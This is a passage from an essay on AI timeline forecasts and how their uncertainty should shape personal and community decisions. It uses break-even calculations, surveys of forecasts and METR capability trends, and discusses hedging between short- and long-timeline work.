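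It isn't clear that short timelines are a reason to save less. Ord would count AI that makes half of all people permanently unemployable as transformative, and people who can no longer earn wages especially need savings. Spending everything now makes sense if AI will kill people or make all of them rich, but not if it takes their jobs and leaves prices and rents roughly as they are. The early case therefore contains its own mirror hypothesis, and someone who stops paying into a pension because of AI should have a view about which kind of early arrival is most likely.

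Abandoning a degree is easier to reverse than spending a pension, since many universities let students return, but returning at 35 with children and rent to pay is harder than staying at 22. The harm also depends on what the student does instead. One who leaves to work on AI safety may have ten years of experience by 2035, which for many jobs is worth as much as the degree. Greenblatt's reply covers this student, but not one who leaves because no qualification seems worth having in a world about to end, since leaving in despair builds no experience that could transfer to other work.

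Personal losses can also reduce how much people can help others. A researcher who has spent their savings and has no pension may have to leave a poorly paid safety organisation in their late thirties. If AI arrives a few years later, the field will have lost an experienced person shortly before it needed them most.

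## Does the evidence favour one side of the timeline wager, and what follows for action?

Someone deciding whether to start a pension or leave a poorly paid safety job needs some idea of how likely early AI is. Pascal's reader had no good way to answer the corresponding question about gods. Duncan weighed scripture against a moral argument and could not say which god was more likely. The probabilities of early and late AI are easier to compare. Both are substantial, so nobody has to detect a difference of one part in a billion, and researchers publish new evidence about the speed of progress almost every month.

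Such evidence can change a decision. Suppose a person gives AI a 15% chance of arriving within three years, then sees a test result that is twice as likely if AI is that close as if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, the probability rises to about 26%. Whether the person should now act differently depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do.

### The break-even probability

Let B be what an action gains if AI comes soon, and C what it costs if AI comes late, both compared with the best alternative. If p is the probability that AI comes soon, the expected value of acting is:

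EV = p × B − (1 − p) × C

This is above zero if and only if:

p > C / (B + C)

If B is 4 and C is 1, the break-even probability is 1/5, or 20%. A person who gives early AI a 25% chance expects to gain 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 units and should act. A person at 15% expects to lose 0.25 units and shouldn't. The test result that moved someone from 15% to 26% would reverse their decision. But if C doubles to 2, the break-even probability rises to 2/6, or about 33%, and the same result would not change their decision.

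This is the earlier condition on late harm solved for p, except that C includes missed benefits as well as damage. For the graduate who chose between testing AI models and training for government, testing gained 9 units if AI came early and lost 8 if it came late. Testing was therefore better only if the probability of early AI was above 8/17, or about 47%.

When an action requires little sacrifice, the forecast hardly matters. With a C of 0.2, the break-even point is below 5%, so people who disagree widely about timelines should all act. Forecasts matter when the break-even point falls within the range of probabilities that informed people hold.

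### What forecasters expect

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), from the group behind *AI 2027*, give the shortest of the recent forecasts. In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November, they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as AI so capable that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

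Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in October that AGI could be two to three years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In December 2025 he had thought it might take five to ten years. He has also acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously, which is a reason to treat his dates with some caution.

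Greenblatt gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development within two and a half years, and 50% within five. Multiplier, Coefficient Giving's Substack, converts these periods to September 2028 and March 2031. Ord's median for transformative AI in *Broad Timelines* is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

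The latest median date for AGI, 2050, comes from a panel of experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute. It assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of AGI forecasts, gives the panel's definition of AGI as AI that outperforms the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the July 2026 list of AGI questions showed October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

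| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | When made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that replaces all human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
| Hassabis | AGI | 2028 or 2029 | October 2026 |
| Greenblatt | Full automation of AI research and development | 25% by September 2028, 50% by March 2031 | Early 2026 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | July 2026 |
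| Ord | Transformative AI | Median of 2038 | Early 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | AGI, on the definition above | Median of 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions. An AI could replace the researchers at one company years before it outperformed good lawyers, accountants and teachers at a reasonable price. A forecast with no definition is worse, because nobody can grade it. Lee points out that the *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without explaining what would count as AGI.

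Definitions can't explain the whole gap, though. Ord recommends spreading one's credence over a wide range of years. Anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that equally well-informed people who disagree are almost certainly wrong, and Ord thinks this is hard to justify when those people come from different fields and know different things.

Past accuracy is one reason to give some forecasters more weight than others. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI the most, and AI experts were also too slow. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. This is a reason to move the panel's date earlier, but not to adopt the company leaders' dates, since a person can predict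 the next 18 months of progress well and still be wrong about how much progress AGI requires.

The AI Futures forecast assumes no slowdown, so anyone using it has to account for the chance of one. If someone thinks a superhuman AI researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and that a slowdown preventing this has a 30% chance, the probability to put into the formula is 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. Someone working to bring about the slowdown should leave out of the 30% whatever part they hope to cause.

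### How fast is AI improving?

METR measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. The latest results appeared on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

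At that rate, the horizon would reach a working year of 50 weeks after 5.6 more doublings, or about 20 months, which is the middle of 2028. This date is not very sensitive to measurement error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed an earlier version of the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error that large would shift the date by only about four months.

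Individual measurements are noisy, but they can still make a forecast look outdated within weeks. In January, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that by March a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and that she already considered her guess much too low.

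A more serious weakness is the kind of task METR uses. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart gives almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people on them. In the original tests, a computer scored every answer, and models never had to work with anyone else. METR has since added more open-ended tasks, and the models did worse on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the tests that the models designed for AI systems useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

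The gap is also large on ordinary work inside AI companies. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks lasting about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. For OpenAI, benchmark scores imply a task length 33 times as long. If task length doubled as quickly on real work as it does on METR's tasks, a 33-fold gap would delay events by only about 18 months. Naam says it doubles more slowly on real work and that the gap grows every month.

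Figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* allow a partial check. From March to October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Since the agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, the length of task they could finish about a quarter of the time had at least doubled in seven months. That is compatible with METR's rate and with one about half as fast. The comparison is rough, because researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

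Another measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains it, estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version, the rise has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's horizon at 80% success. By that rule, the two rates imply doubling times of 4.3 and 3.7 months, close to METR's own figure. This agreement is only weak confirmation because the rule comes from models on METR's chart.

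Both trends also depend heavily on skills that are easy to test. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. It may take months or years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, which makes the skill of choosing one much harder to train.

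### AI that speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts mostly because of a report by METR staff, who spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

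Lifland and colleagues infer that AI alone was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%. They then used several methods to predict when AI could replace human researchers. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave the end of 2027, employees' reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028, and the original model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gave February 2027. Several of these methods use data from Anthropic or METR's report on it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

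METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is hard to check. It discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate of acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other developers' models.

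The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* explains that Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average. If progress only doubled, either the employees exaggerate or something other than their labour limits the research. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress, but a limit that reduces a twelvefold productivity gain to a twofold speedup seems worth explaining before extending the trend.

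Forecasters also have to decide what level of performance would be enough. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had lowered the required time horizon from three years to one after a new model impressed him. With the horizon doubling every four months, that judgement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

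The evidence favours short timelines more than it did a year ago. Rapid progress on checkable tasks, together with signs that AI already speeds up research, makes it hard to defend a probability of only a few per cent that AI will automate AI research within three years. But the evidence doesn't justify near certainty, because the models are weakest at judgement, which they would need before a company could dismiss its researchers. A person could reasonably hold 20%, 40% or 60%. Across that range, an action that gains 4 units if automation arrives in time and loses 1 if it doesn't will at least break even on average. If the loss is 2 units, people at 40% or 60% should still favour the action, but people at 20% should not.

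### Can work for long timelines wait?

Another argument, about the order of work, relies less on forecasts. Delaney observes that people who prepare for early AI can switch to longer-term projects if it doesn't come, while people who prepare for late AI may have no time to switch if it comes early. A commenter on Delaney's post concluded that people should do short-timeline work now and long-timeline work later, if time remains.

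If long-timeline work loses nothing by waiting, this is almost decisive. Suppose an urgent project does 4 units of good if AI comes soon, and a slow project does 6 units if AI comes late. A person has time for both if AI comes late, but only for the one they start with if it comes soon. Starting with the urgent project gains 4 units in the early case and loses nothing in the late one, so C is zero and it is better to start with the urgent project at any probability of early AI above zero.

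But slow work often loses value when it is postponed, as Delaney accepts for community building. If postponing the slow project reduces its value from 6 units to 5, then C is 1 and the break-even probability is 20%. If its value falls to 4, C is 2 and the break-even probability is 33%. For the growing research field that a five-year delay left about 60% smaller, C is 3.6 and the break-even probability is about 47%.

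The option to switch reduces the harm from being wrong but doesn't remove it, and the size of the reduction depends on the project. A book about AI policy may be nearly as useful if its author starts it in 2029, whereas a training programme for teenagers that starts in 2029 produces its first experienced researchers several years later than it could have.

Switching also requires noticing when to switch. If early AI always seems two or three years away, a person can postpone the slow project every year for a decade and make a defensible choice each time. One remedy is to decide in advance what would justify switching. For example, an organisation might agree to start its training programme if AI systems still can't design useful research by the end of 2028. Another remedy is to have somebody else start the slow project now.

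### Hedging, betting and dividing the work

Ord distinguishes hedging against early AI from betting on it. People who hedge put somewhat more effort into short timelines than the probability alone would justify, because society is least prepared for them. People who bet act as if AI is certain to come soon. Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge more. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have begun to bet, but he isn't sure, because nobody knows how they divide their effort overall.

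Diminishing returns give a community a reason to hedge even when an individual should specialise. Assume again that each doubling of effort does the same amount of good, and that this amount is three times as large if AI is early. The best division of effort is then proportional to probability times leverage:

| Probability of early AI | Share of effort for early AI |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 25% |
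| 25% | 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.75) = 50% |
| 50% | 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.5) = 75% |

In every row, the community gives early AI a share of effort larger than its probability and still leaves a substantial share for late AI. Changes in the forecast also affect the community less sharply than they affect an individual. A person with a break-even point of 20% reverses their decision when their credence moves from 19% to 21%, whereas a community whose credence moves by the same amount shifts about 3% of its effort.

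The figure of three is a guess in Coefficient Giving's post about the value of work before 2029, and the post's example of a master's degree shows how much it can matter. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more effective. If AI arrives at the end of 2033, a student has seven ordinary years of work without the degree or five more effective years with it. Five times 1.4 is seven, so the options tie. In the post's calculations, the degree becomes the better option when the most important decisions are spread over many possible years, but the worse one when the value of work before 2029 is also tripled. A student who considered only the median date would miss both changes.

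Delaney suggests that people already in important government posts or at leading AI companies should concentrate on very short timelines, and school pupils on longer ones, even if they all hold the same forecast. The official has influence now that may not last, while the pupil will have almost none before 2028. The type of work also matters. A company's internal safety rules can make a difference within months, whereas Delaney expects work on Chinese domestic policy to be useful mainly on medium and long timelines.

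This division is better than asking everyone to split their own time, since half a PhD and half a government career are worth little. But nobody coordinates it. If everyone reads the same alarming report and moves to urgent work, the community ends up betting on short timelines, even though each member meant to hedge. Funders can best prevent this because they see many projects and can pay some people to stay where they are.

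### Paying for better information

A person close to the break-even point would benefit most from knowing more. The action that gains 4 units if AI comes soon and loses 1 if it comes late breaks even at a 20% chance of early AI. Someone who puts that chance at 15% declines and gets nothing. If they could find out for certain when AI will arrive, they would act only in the early case, for an average gain of 0.15 × 4 = 0.6 units. At 20%, the same knowledge is worth 0.8 units. At 60%, it is worth only 0.4, because the person would act anyway and would use the knowledge only to avoid the loss in the late case.

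No research gives certainty, and good tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates that timing two experts on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of skilled work and could easily cost over a million dollars. That is a lot for an academic laboratory, but little for funders deciding how to spend hundreds of millions. The most valuable new tests would measure judgement, because more evidence that models can write code would surprise few people.

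Some of the best information already exists inside AI companies. OpenAI argues that governments should require AI developers to report publicly how far AI is accelerating their research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the company's redactions make METR's conclusions harder to check, but says that revealing the causes of the acceleration could help competitors go faster. This is a plausible counter-wager against publishing, since a competitor could copy a successful method, but it applies much more to the methods than to the measured speed. A company could also show the details to government inspectors without showing them to its rivals.

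Waiting for better information is a decision too. Ord compares a government that puts off preparing for AI to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until AI is almost here, when only hurried and clumsy measures will be possible. Research into timelines should therefore continue alongside action.

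### Measures that hold on any timeline

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks forecasts get far too much attention. She argues that the risk of catastrophe has been high enough to act on for at least two years, and that a plan which changes with every new forecast is probably too fragile to pursue. She favours an indefinite pause on developing more powerful models, whether AI is progressing quickly or slowly.

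Elmore looks for actions whose C in the formula is zero or less, which are worth taking at any probability of early AI. Clark's "no regret" policies meet the same standard. But a pause could still backfire if some developers secretly ignored it, regardless of when AI would have arrived.

Timelines also matter when a robust measure competes with a specialised one for the same money. Suppose the robust measure does 1 unit of good whenever AI arrives, while the specialised one does 4 units of good if AI is early and 1 unit of harm if it is late. The specialised measure then has the higher expected value if the probability of early AI is above 40%. Someone who puts that probability at 25% should follow Elmore's advice, while someone who accepts the AI Futures forecast should probably not.

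Another forum user answered Elmore that many of the people who will make the most important decisions don't yet expect powerful AI within the decade, and that careful forecasts have helped to persuade them. She replied that forecasts cause panic and invite arguments about details. Both effects seem real, and there have been examples of each in the years since *AI 2027*.

Elmore is most persuasive about people who abandon good projects. She describes some who gave up work that might have peaked in 2029, spent months looking for something faster, and found something worse. They treated the median date as a deadline, but a project that grows until 2029 may already do some good in 2027 and 2028. Even if the median is 2028, there is a 50% chance that the project will have more time than that.
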